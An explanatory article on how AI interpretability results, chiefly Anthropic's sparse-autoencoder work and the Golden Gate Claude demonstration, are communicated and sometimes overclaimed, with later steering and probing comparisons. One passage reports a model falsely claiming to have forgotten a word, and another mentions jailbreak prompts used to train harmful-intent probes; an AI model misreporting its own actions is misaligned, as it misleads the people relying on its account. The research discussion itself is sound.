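# Public demonstrations and overclaiming in communicating interpretability progress

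## How interpretability findings reach the public

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Its best-known results concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many of them come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Specialists read the technical papers, while everyone else learns about the findings from company posts, videos, news reports, executives' essays and policy documents. These accounts can overstate or understate a finding, as studies of exaggeration in science news have shown for other fields.

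### Why a model needs explaining

Developers of a language model write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The methods the model ends up using are a by-product of that process, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes them directly. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but does not design the shape.

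The developers can print out all of the model's numbers, but this explains very little because no single number stands for an idea. Anthropic explained in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, a May 2024 post, that each concept involves many of the model's neurons, its basic computing units, and that each neuron plays a part in many concepts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a nearly identical sentence in its training data.

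As the model processes those words, it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its successive stages, or layers. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers associate with a concept, such as Texas. Researchers choose the label by looking at the passages on which the feature is most active and describing what those passages share. A circuit is a group of features connected so that activity in some raises or lowers activity in others. In the Dallas case, "Dallas" features raised activity in "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features raised activity in features that favour the output "Austin".

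Steering means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in the model's activations without changing the model's behaviour. If a probe learned to identify the state, that would show only that the activations contain this information.

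A baseline is a simpler method that researchers compare with a new one. The baseline for getting the model to answer "Sacramento" is to type "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Researchers ran the steering experiment to test how the model reaches its answer, but the comparison with this baseline matters once someone presents steering as a practical way to control a model.

### The sparse autoencoder

Since 2023, the best-known tool for finding features in a model's activations has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the resulting features was the basis of Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration of a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The Dallas study used a closely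 related tool.

Write $x$ for an activation. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adds an offset $b_i$, and replaces any negative result with zero (that last operation is the ReLU). The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

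Here $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$. The decoder scales each direction by the activity of its feature, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset $b$. Training then adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, so training leaves most of them at zero for any given piece of text. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to match.

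The formula contains no term for meaning. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features, only one active at a time, could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly but offer no insight into the model. Researchers discovered empirically that the procedure tends to produce human-readable concepts, and they have to check this feature by feature.

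The figures from Claude 3 Sonnet need similar care. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This percentage measures how closely the reconstructions match the original activations at one layer. It does not mean that anyone can explain 65% of what the model does, though a reader who saw the figure alone could easily think so. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

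### From paper to policy document

The Dallas result passed through most of the usual stages, beginning with a technical paper for other researchers. Lindsey and colleagues describe the limits of their work near the top of the paper. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, which they call "existence proofs", are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

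On the same day, 27 March 2025, Anthropic published *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a short illustrated post for customers, journalists and members of the public who will never read the paper. Companies often add a video or a live demonstration, which takes even less effort to follow. The July 2026 release on a "global workspace" inside Claude used nearly all of these formats. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised a much longer paper and pointed to published code, an interactive demonstration and commentary by invited outside experts, and the release also included a video.

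Journalists writing for general or business readers may work from any of these versions. VentureBeat interviewed Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the 2025 paper. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) appeared on the day of the release and took most of its quotations from the company's video and X post.

Executives write about findings later and for a different purpose. Amodei's essay, addressed to companies, scientists and governments, came out about a month after the Dallas paper. He uses the Dallas example as evidence of progress in arguing for more interpretability research, disclosure rules for AI companies and controls on chip exports. Advocacy groups, officials and companies' policy staff write policy documents for people who draft or vote on rules. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, opens with a health chatbot that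 reassures a user instead of flagging a serious symptom, and raises the question of whether anyone could trace the cause.

Findings do not always reach the public in the same order or through the same channels. Anthropic's 2024 post already came with a policy memo. The company also restated the 2024 findings for business customers in an undated information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, which says interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model arrived at a particular output. The 2024 post was more careful and said Anthropic had yet to show that the features could improve safety.

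### Five kinds of claim

Readers can compare a paper with a press report by sorting the claims in each by kind. The claim may be that an internal pattern accompanies a concept or behaviour (an existence claim), or that changing the pattern changes what the model does (a causal claim). It may also be that the method accounts for a given share of the model's computation (a coverage claim), does a practical job better than a baseline (a usefulness claim), or can show a model to be safe (an assurance claim).

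A hypothetical example shows how similar these claims can sound. Suppose researchers study a model that helps lawyers and find a feature that seems to correlate with citations of nonexistent court cases.

| Kind of claim | The finding in those terms | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "A feature is active when the model cites a made-up case." | Measurements on citations that played no part in finding or labelling the feature, including real but obscure cases that might also activate it |
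| Causal | "Lowering the feature makes the model invent fewer cases." | Steering while the model runs, compared with equally large changes in unrelated directions, and a check that the model still cites real cases |
| Coverage | "The feature accounts for most of the computation behind made-up cases." | A representative sample of made-up cases, the share of them that depends on the feature, and a search for other routes to the same output |
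| Usefulness | "Monitoring the feature catches made-up cases better than existing checks." | A comparison, on the same citations, with a probe and with simply looking each case up in a court database |
| Assurance | "A model that passes this check is safe for legal work." | A measured rate of misses across topics, model versions and prompts designed to defeat the check, and tests for the other ways in which legal advice can go wrong |

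Researchers have drawn up similar scales for their own use. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can read refusal from that layer, but the layer may not cause it, because something earlier in the model might cause both the activations and the refusal. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a causal claim under the conditions tested. It does not show that the edited pattern is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect would survive a new kind of attack. Joshi and colleagues add that papers in the field often report correlations in causal language, so some overstatement occurs before a press office sees the work.

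Even a successful edit can mislead people about how a model normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which the edited direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried a signal from the first part to the second, changing the answer through a pathway the model had not been using.

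Usefulness is a separate question, and it depends on how a method compares with a baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, towards a chosen output language. Directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, and directions built from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two pipelines worked at different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. But someone shown only a few good examples of the second method would not have guessed that the first existed. The survey also points out that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of its mechanism is wrong, so the five kinds are not successive steps.

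By this measure, the Dallas study supports an existence claim and a causal claim about a few prompts. Its coverage is low, as the paper states, and it does not attempt to provide assurance.

### Overclaiming, and its opposite

Overclaiming means stating or implying a stronger kind of claim than the evidence supports, including by leaving out limits that the researchers stated. The simplest form is a false statement. For example, the company post might state that the feature was active in 90% of the made-up court cases when the paper reported 60%. Anyone with both documents could catch that error.

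An omitted caveat is harder to catch, since every remaining sentence may be defensible. Lindsey and colleagues found that two-step reasoning about Dallas "coexists alongside" a shortcut. The company post says the model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", and Amodei's essay describes only the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The post does tell readers that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but it doesn't mention the shortcut. A reader of the post would wrongly conclude that the experiment had ruled the shortcut out.

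Public accounts sometimes keep a paper's caveats. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the "mere existence" of features related to lying or power-seeking. The 2024 post gave the same caution in plain words about a feature linked to flattery, whose presence meant that Claude could flatter users, not that it would.

Some terms suggest more than researchers have measured. The 2026 post describes Claude as having a word "on its mind" when a pattern is active, but defines that pattern as internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say the word later. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that researchers should call a model's intermediate steps "intermediate computations" rather than "thoughts", because human terms have led even experts to overestimate these systems. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment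 Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) argues that part of the problem is that words like "intention" have no settled computational meaning, so researchers measure a stand-in.

Researchers use anthropomorphic language in their own papers, not just in press releases. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used software that blanks out a system's name in a sentence and estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". By December 2024, 48% of abstracts mentioning large language models had at least one sentence where "he" or "she" was the better fit, up from just over 40% in January 2023. In an older collection of language-technology papers, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates of such language. Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to ban it, and consider it a useful aid to understanding hard ideas.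 Whether a term misleads the public depends largely on whether its definition is repeated with it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude reasons "in its head", and explain in a note that they mean computation before any text appears.

Accounts can also understate progress. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, showed that researchers kept citing a 2017 demonstration of brittle language systems as though it described current ones, although the best systems of 2017 made more than twice as many errors as their successors. He thought this habit was harmful because people who run a system and see it work have little reason to trust a critic who tells them it cannot, and may then ignore the same critic's accurate warnings about harm. Interpretability progress can be understated too. Anthropic opens its sheet for business customers with the statement that "nobody understands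 how large language models work". This is roughly fair as a description of whole models, but without qualification it leaves out the partial explanations that the company's own researchers have published, and it makes whatever the company offers next look more significant.

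## Golden Gate Claude: what the demonstration did and showed

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its study of the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. Later that week the company let the public chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which it had raised the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal level. This version was online for 24 hours and mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

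Eight months before the study, the same team had found readable features in a language model with only one layer, and other researchers had since tried similar techniques on somewhat larger models. The approach could still have failed on a commercial model, either because it required too much computation or because large models work differently from small ones. To test this, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using at the time.

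### Three autoencoders on one layer

The team trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The autoencoders differed in how many features they could learn.

| Features | Share that were dead (never active) | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

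Between the second autoencoder and the third, the number of features rose eightfold, but the number of live ones only about fourfold.

An autoencoder's size also affects what each feature stands for. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest, which produced the bridge feature, had eleven more specific ones. The concepts researchers find in the model therefore depend partly on how large an autoencoder they train.

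### Finding the bridge feature

The team could not read through 34 million features, so they searched with short prompts. They gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features were most active on the last word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

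The team then checked whether the label fitted. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, used a scale from 0 (text unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match) to score roughly 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. The text was almost always about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but was sometimes about a similar bridge or another tourist attraction when it was weakly active.

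The reverse, that the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up, was harder to establish because the researchers had no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Greek, Japanese and Vietnamese. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature on each version. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

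These checks are strong evidence that this one feature exists. The researchers chose it and three others because these four were easy to interpret, and said they did not represent the rest. In a separate test, the researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average.

### How clamping works

To change the model's behaviour, the team "clamped" the feature, which means holding it at a chosen value whatever the text. The autoencoder rebuilds an activation $x$ only approximately, as $\hat{x}$, so the method first sets aside the part that the autoencoder misses:

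$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

It then rebuilds the activation with the bridge feature, number $k$, at a fixed value $c$ in place of its real activity $f_k(x)$, and adds the missing part back:

$$x' = b + \sum_{i \neq k} f_i(x)\, d_i + c\, d_k + e$$

As before, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset. The model's later layers then run on $x'$ instead of $x$. The team made this change at every token of every input.

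Adding $e$ back matters because the reconstructions failed to explain up to 35% of the variance in the activations. Without $e$, the model would lose the unexplained part, and nobody could tell whether a change in its answers came from the bridge feature or from losing that information.

As an invented example, suppose a user has asked how to spend ten dollars, the activation has only three numbers, $x = (4,\ 1,\ -0.5)$, and the offset $b$ is zero. A "money" feature with direction $(1, 0, 0)$ has an activity of 3.5, and the bridge feature, with direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, has an activity of 0.

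1. The autoencoder's reconstruction is $3.5 \times (1, 0, 0) = (3.5,\ 0,\ 0)$.
2. The error is $(4,\ 1,\ -0.5) - (3.5,\ 0,\ 0) = (0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$.
3. The highest activity that the researchers have ever observed for the bridge feature is 2, and they clamp it at ten times that, so $c = 20$. The new reconstruction is $(3.5,\ 0,\ 0) + 20 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3.5,\ 12,\ 16)$.
4. With the error added back, the new activation is $(4,\ 13,\ 15.5)$.

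The first number, which carries the information about money, has not changed. But the activation is now about five times as long, and nearly all of it points towards the bridge.

The formula also has a shorter form. Since $x$ equals $\hat{x} + e$, every feature except the bridge cancels out:

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_k(x)\big)\, d_k$$

In the example, this is $(4,\ 1,\ -0.5) + 20 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, which gives the same answer. Clamping one feature therefore adds a multiple of one direction to the activation. Researchers had already been steering models by adding directions, which they usually found by comparing the model's activations on two sets of example texts. The demonstration differed in taking its direction from a feature.

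In the paper, raising the feature to ten times its observed maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond a feature's observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features together, while they were raising only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

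### A day online

Anthropic announced the demo in a short post for general readers. The company wrote that Golden Gate Claude would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend $10, and would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day if asked for a love story. It described the features as concepts it had found in the "mind" of Claude (the quotation marks are Anthropic's) and warned that the model might behave in unexpected and "even jarring" ways.

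Much of the post explains that Anthropic had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Anthropic had not asked the model to do some "play-acting", added a system prompt (a standing instruction that accompanies every message) telling it to pretend to be a bridge, or fine-tuned it, which would have meant training it further on new examples. The phrase "precise, surgical" is a fair description of the edit, which alters one direction and leaves the others alone, but is less accurate about the effect, since the edit disrupted answers on every subject.

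The public was mostly delighted. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison called the demo "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it for pet pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", supposedly a good match for the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and leave the bridge open to pedestrians.

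Some users wanted to use the technique. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, collected reactions from that week. One user thought an AI tutor with this much enthusiasm for a chosen subject would be an "incredible way to learn". Another replied that the current setting "breaks the model too much", so much that it misread questions, and wished for a slider. Mowshowitz expected steering to be very useful in practice and imagined sliders for humour and brevity.

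Others found the demo unsettling. In UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a researcher gave Claude 3 Opus a set of Golden Gate Claude's answers, presented them as an interview with a dementia patient, and asked for a diagnosis. The model's report listed confabulation and constant repetition of one theme, and suggested a form of frontotemporal dementia. The researcher's more serious concern was that someone could use the same method to make a model favour a particular politician.

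Press accounts presented the model as confused. VentureBeat's headline, *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, attributed a belief to Claude, but the experiment had shown only that the model produced sentences such as "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic had encouraged this reading by writing in its post about the paper that the change gave Claude "an identity crisis". The episode stayed in public memory. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* used it in 2025 to explain what a feature is, and Amodei retold it in his essay that spring.

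### What the demo was evidence for

The demo gave strong public evidence that raising this feature causes the model to write about the Golden Gate Bridge. An equally large push in an arbitrary direction might well have disrupted the model, but it would be very unlikely to have produced a coherent love story about a car and a bridge. The effect was also large enough to see without statistics.

Another strength of the demonstration was that users chose the prompts. In a paper, researchers choose the examples, and readers cannot tell how many failures they left out. With Golden Gate Claude, anyone could try to find a question that kept the bridge out of the answer, and Anthropic had no opportunity to hide the results. The model was also visibly broken, so people were unlikely to take it for a finished product or a safer chatbot. A demo of a subtly improved model would have been much easier to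 mistake for proof of reliable control.

Users had to take it on trust that the change was internal. A chatbot instructed to pretend to be a bridge could have given similar answers, and nobody outside the company could inspect the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is proprietary. The evidence for an internal change came from the paper.

The causal claim is also limited. The researchers set the feature to ten times the highest level observed in ordinary text, and the model's response may not show how it normally uses the feature. A better test of normal use is to switch a feature off and see how the model's output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most weakened the answer "Sacramento" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.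 The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a feature can matter to the answer without being among the most active. The researchers called this "a somewhat cherry-picked example", and on some other prompts the same analysis revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

Anthropic went further in its post about the paper, concluding from the steering results that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The researchers were less sure in the paper's limitations section. They had trained the autoencoders for accuracy and sparsity, but wrote that it was unclear whether these measures captured what they cared about.

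The demo gave almost no evidence about coverage. Since every other feature cancels out of the clamping formula, Golden Gate Claude would have behaved identically even if the autoencoder's other 34 million features had been meaningless. The paper's own test of coverage was discouraging. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder.

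The Golden Gate Bridge is world-famous, which makes it among the easiest concepts for this method to find, because whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in text. In an autoencoder with N live features, a concept had about an even chance of having a feature if it appeared roughly once in N tokens. For the largest autoencoder, that was about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion live features for the same chance.

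Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. This caveat did reach the public. Anthropic repeated it in its post, and Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted the researchers' admission that they had no estimate of how many features exist. VentureBeat also said the work was early and limited, but it contrasted the millions of known features with "billions" in the largest models, a total the researchers had not claimed to know.

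Specialists disagreed mainly about how useful the work was. On 5 May, before the paper appeared, the AI researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what it would contain. He gave probabilities of 80% or more to three kinds of illustrative experiment, such as picking a feature that looks interpretable and turning it up or down. He gave 25% or less to each of seven more demanding results, such as removing a harmful behaviour in a way that competes with existing methods. The paper contained only the three likely results. *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) concluded that the paper was full of "brilliant experiments" but relied on "streetlight demos", in which researchers look where they already know they will find something. Casper argued that a fairer test would start from a list of desired changes and compare sparse autoencoders with other ways of making them.

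Mowshowitz thought this standard unreasonable for a paper on whether the technique worked at all on a large model. He also reported interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's explanation of why the two sides were arguing about different things. Nanda believed much of the excitement came from people who had never heard of steering and thought that making a model obsessed with a bridge was new. In his view, critics were responding to that impression, whereas the researchers had aimed to show that sparse autoencoders scale and find abstract features. Nanda credited Anthropic with steering the largest model he had seen steered, but called this a difference "in degree not kind".

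The paper includes one small comparison with a baseline. For each of seven features that had steered the model successfully, Templeton and colleagues used an older method to build a rival direction from the same one or two example texts that had helped them find the feature. The rival worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was not among the seven, and the researchers noted that the older method might do as well or better with more examples. The test also left out the simplest baseline, prompting the model. Anthropic nevertheless told business customers in its information sheet that the demo was "potentially pointing the way" to much stronger control by users, and that such methods might improve on prompting. Researchers did not test that idea against baselines until later.

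The demo provided no assurance of safety, and Anthropic did not claim any in the post announcing it. Anthropic wrote that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to deception or criminal activity, and that "with further research" the work could help make models safer. But the post left out the paper's warnings about such features. When the team clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Templeton and colleagues explained that this did not mean the model would say racist things in normal operation, since they were forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist. They also cautioned that features for dangerous AI and for consciousness, which became active when someone asked the model about itself, did not show that it had malicious goals or was conscious. Those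 features might have been active because the model was explaining that it was harmless or had no feelings.

The paper came closest to a safety application in a test on a single prompt. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it claimed that it had. When they raised a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They presented this as a case study and wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They expressed the "hope" that interpretability might one day serve as a "test set for safety", a way to check whether a model that seems safe in training will remain so in use. In its post about the paper, Anthropic wrote that the techniques "can provide" such a test set, and added two paragraphs later that it had yet to show the features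 could improve safety.

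## Whether steering by feature gave reliable control

Golden Gate Claude demonstrated steering with one famous concept, at a strength that spoiled most answers. It still encouraged the idea that developers would soon be able to turn any concept in a model up or down. To be a practical control, steering would have to work on concepts chosen in advance, leave the rest of the answer intact, and do at least as well as a written instruction.

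Stephen Casper looked for evidence of this kind in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and did not find it. In *EIS XIII* he used his ten predictions to score the paper. For each result to which he had given probability $p$, the paper gained $1-p$ points if it contained the result and lost $p$ points if it did not. The total was −0.74, meaning that the paper contained 0.74 fewer of the predicted results than he expected (3, compared with 3.74, the sum of his probabilities).

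One reader objected to the criticism, asking whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper repeated his call for a preset list of edits and a comparison with other methods, but conceded that a fair comparison would be hard to design because an autoencoder requires a lot of computation before anyone can make the first edit. Another reader found the criticism too strong, since outsiders could run the missing comparisons but could not test the method on a large commercial model. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten results within a year. The market closed in June 2025 with the answer "no".

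### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Five months after the demonstration, Anthropic tested steering with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). Researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and had the model answer multiple-choice questions at each setting. MMLU tested knowledge of many academic subjects, PubMedQA tested knowledge of medical research, and BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias. The remaining questions asked for opinions on abortion and immigration.

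For all 29 features, knowledge scores held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths use the same scale as the original paper, the bridge feature's tenfold setting was well outside the sweet spot.

In the company's *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while increasing the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, some of the model's endings used "he" and some used "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing. At 12, it never completed the sentence and wrote about women in elementary teaching instead.

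Within the sweet spot, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced those answers by 47%. Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered bias scores in all nine categories (by 17% for age) without reducing accuracy on the same test.

Other effects were harder to foresee. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, but it raised the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic's explanation was that its researchers had chosen features by looking at the text that activates them, and there is no inherent reason for that text to match what the model does when someone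 turns the feature up. The company concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes".

Prompts had side effects too. Durmus and colleagues wrote five instructions on abortion, ranging from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition. Across these instructions, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from about 13% to 83%, but the share of anti-immigration answers also varied, from 16% to 51%. An instruction to oppose abortion "generally" had more effect than an instruction to oppose it "strongly". The researchers did not say which method worked better. Their comparison covered two topics and only multiple-choice answers, so it could not show whether steering or prompting gives better control of ordinary conversation.

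### Steering as a product

Less than four weeks after Anthropic published these mixed results, the interpretability company Goodfire was promoting steering to software developers. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024), it wrote that modifying a feature was "as easy as testing a new prompt" and amounted to fine-tuning without data or code. According to Goodfire, a business with ten kinds of customer could adjust features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts, and users could have sliders for the style of an answer or the number of trumpets in a piece of generated music.

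Goodfire limited its claims by presenting steering as an addition to prompting and advising developers to use fine-tuning to teach a model new facts. But its evidence was thin. The company showed a chart of average response length at different strengths of a conciseness feature. It did not report whether the shorter answers were any good or whether a prompt would have shortened them equally well, which it needed to do to support its claims that steering was useful.

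In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice that it had deprecated the demonstration interface and the API that let developers use the tool in their own software. It gave no reason, and companies retire products for many reasons besides poor performance. The same month, Goodfire's *Intentional design* described a different ambition, to use interpretability to steer how models are trained.

### The comparison with prompting

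Researchers outside the AI companies ran the large comparison that Casper had wanted. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers. They used two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts for each of the four layers they examined. The concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder features, so each was supposed to have a matching feature.

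For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary requests at 14 different steering strengths. The researchers used half the requests to choose the best strength and the other half to measure performance. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

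The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. An entertaining demonstration can therefore score very badly. A fluent answer full of bridges that ignores the user's question would get 2, 2 and 0, which have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0.

| Method | How it introduces the concept | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction placed before the request | 0.894 |
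| LoRA | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 |

Prompting had a 94.5% win rate against steering with autoencoder features, counting ties as half a win. The gap was widest on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and feature steering scored less than 0.2.

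Wu and colleagues also tried replacing each labelled feature with whichever feature best detected the concept in example texts. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. As in Anthropic's test, a feature that detected a concept well could still be poor at making the model produce it.

The researchers attributed part of the poor result to the labels, which were written by software and often described particular words instead of broader ideas. A feature could score low even if it steered well towards something other than its label. One could also object that prompting has an advantage because developers train chatbots to follow prompts. That advantage matters for judging autoencoders as science, but a developer choosing a tool can make use of it.

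In another experiment, closer to the original demonstration, a team outside Anthropic tried to repeat it on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a feature for the Eiffel Tower. No single steering strength worked for both of these prompts, "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by presenting itself as a large metal structure, but the business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive nonsense.

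The best compromise was a steering strength of about twice the feature's highest observed activity, far below the ten times used in Anthropic's paper. The team scored responses to 400 requests on the same three measures as *AxBench*, but with a different judge. The steered model averaged 0.44, and an unsteered model told to mention the tower in every response averaged 1.67. Much of the difference came from fluency, because steering made the model repeat itself.

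The team had first added the same amount of the tower direction each time. It then tried clamping, which adds less when the feature is already active. Clamping produced more references to the tower without making the answers less fluent, although *AxBench* had found that adding worked better on the Gemma models. Discouraging repeated words also helped. Steering eight tower features at once worked only marginally better than steering one, which is evidence against the idea that Golden Gate Claude was erratic only because Anthropic had raised a single feature. Prompting still worked much better than every version of steering. The experiment covered one concept in one small model, and the tenfold setting may have worked for Anthropic because Claude 3 Sonnet is a different model with different features.

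### Google DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported on a related question, whether autoencoder features are good at detecting a concept that people care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's refusals. Others contained alarming text but made a harmless request, such as counting its words. The team then tested the probes on different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless framings that had not appeared in training.

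An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, scored 0.999 out of 1 on new kinds of prompt. A probe that used only one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. The team had expected the reverse, because it thought a few meaningful features would be less easily misled by coincidental patterns in the training data. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

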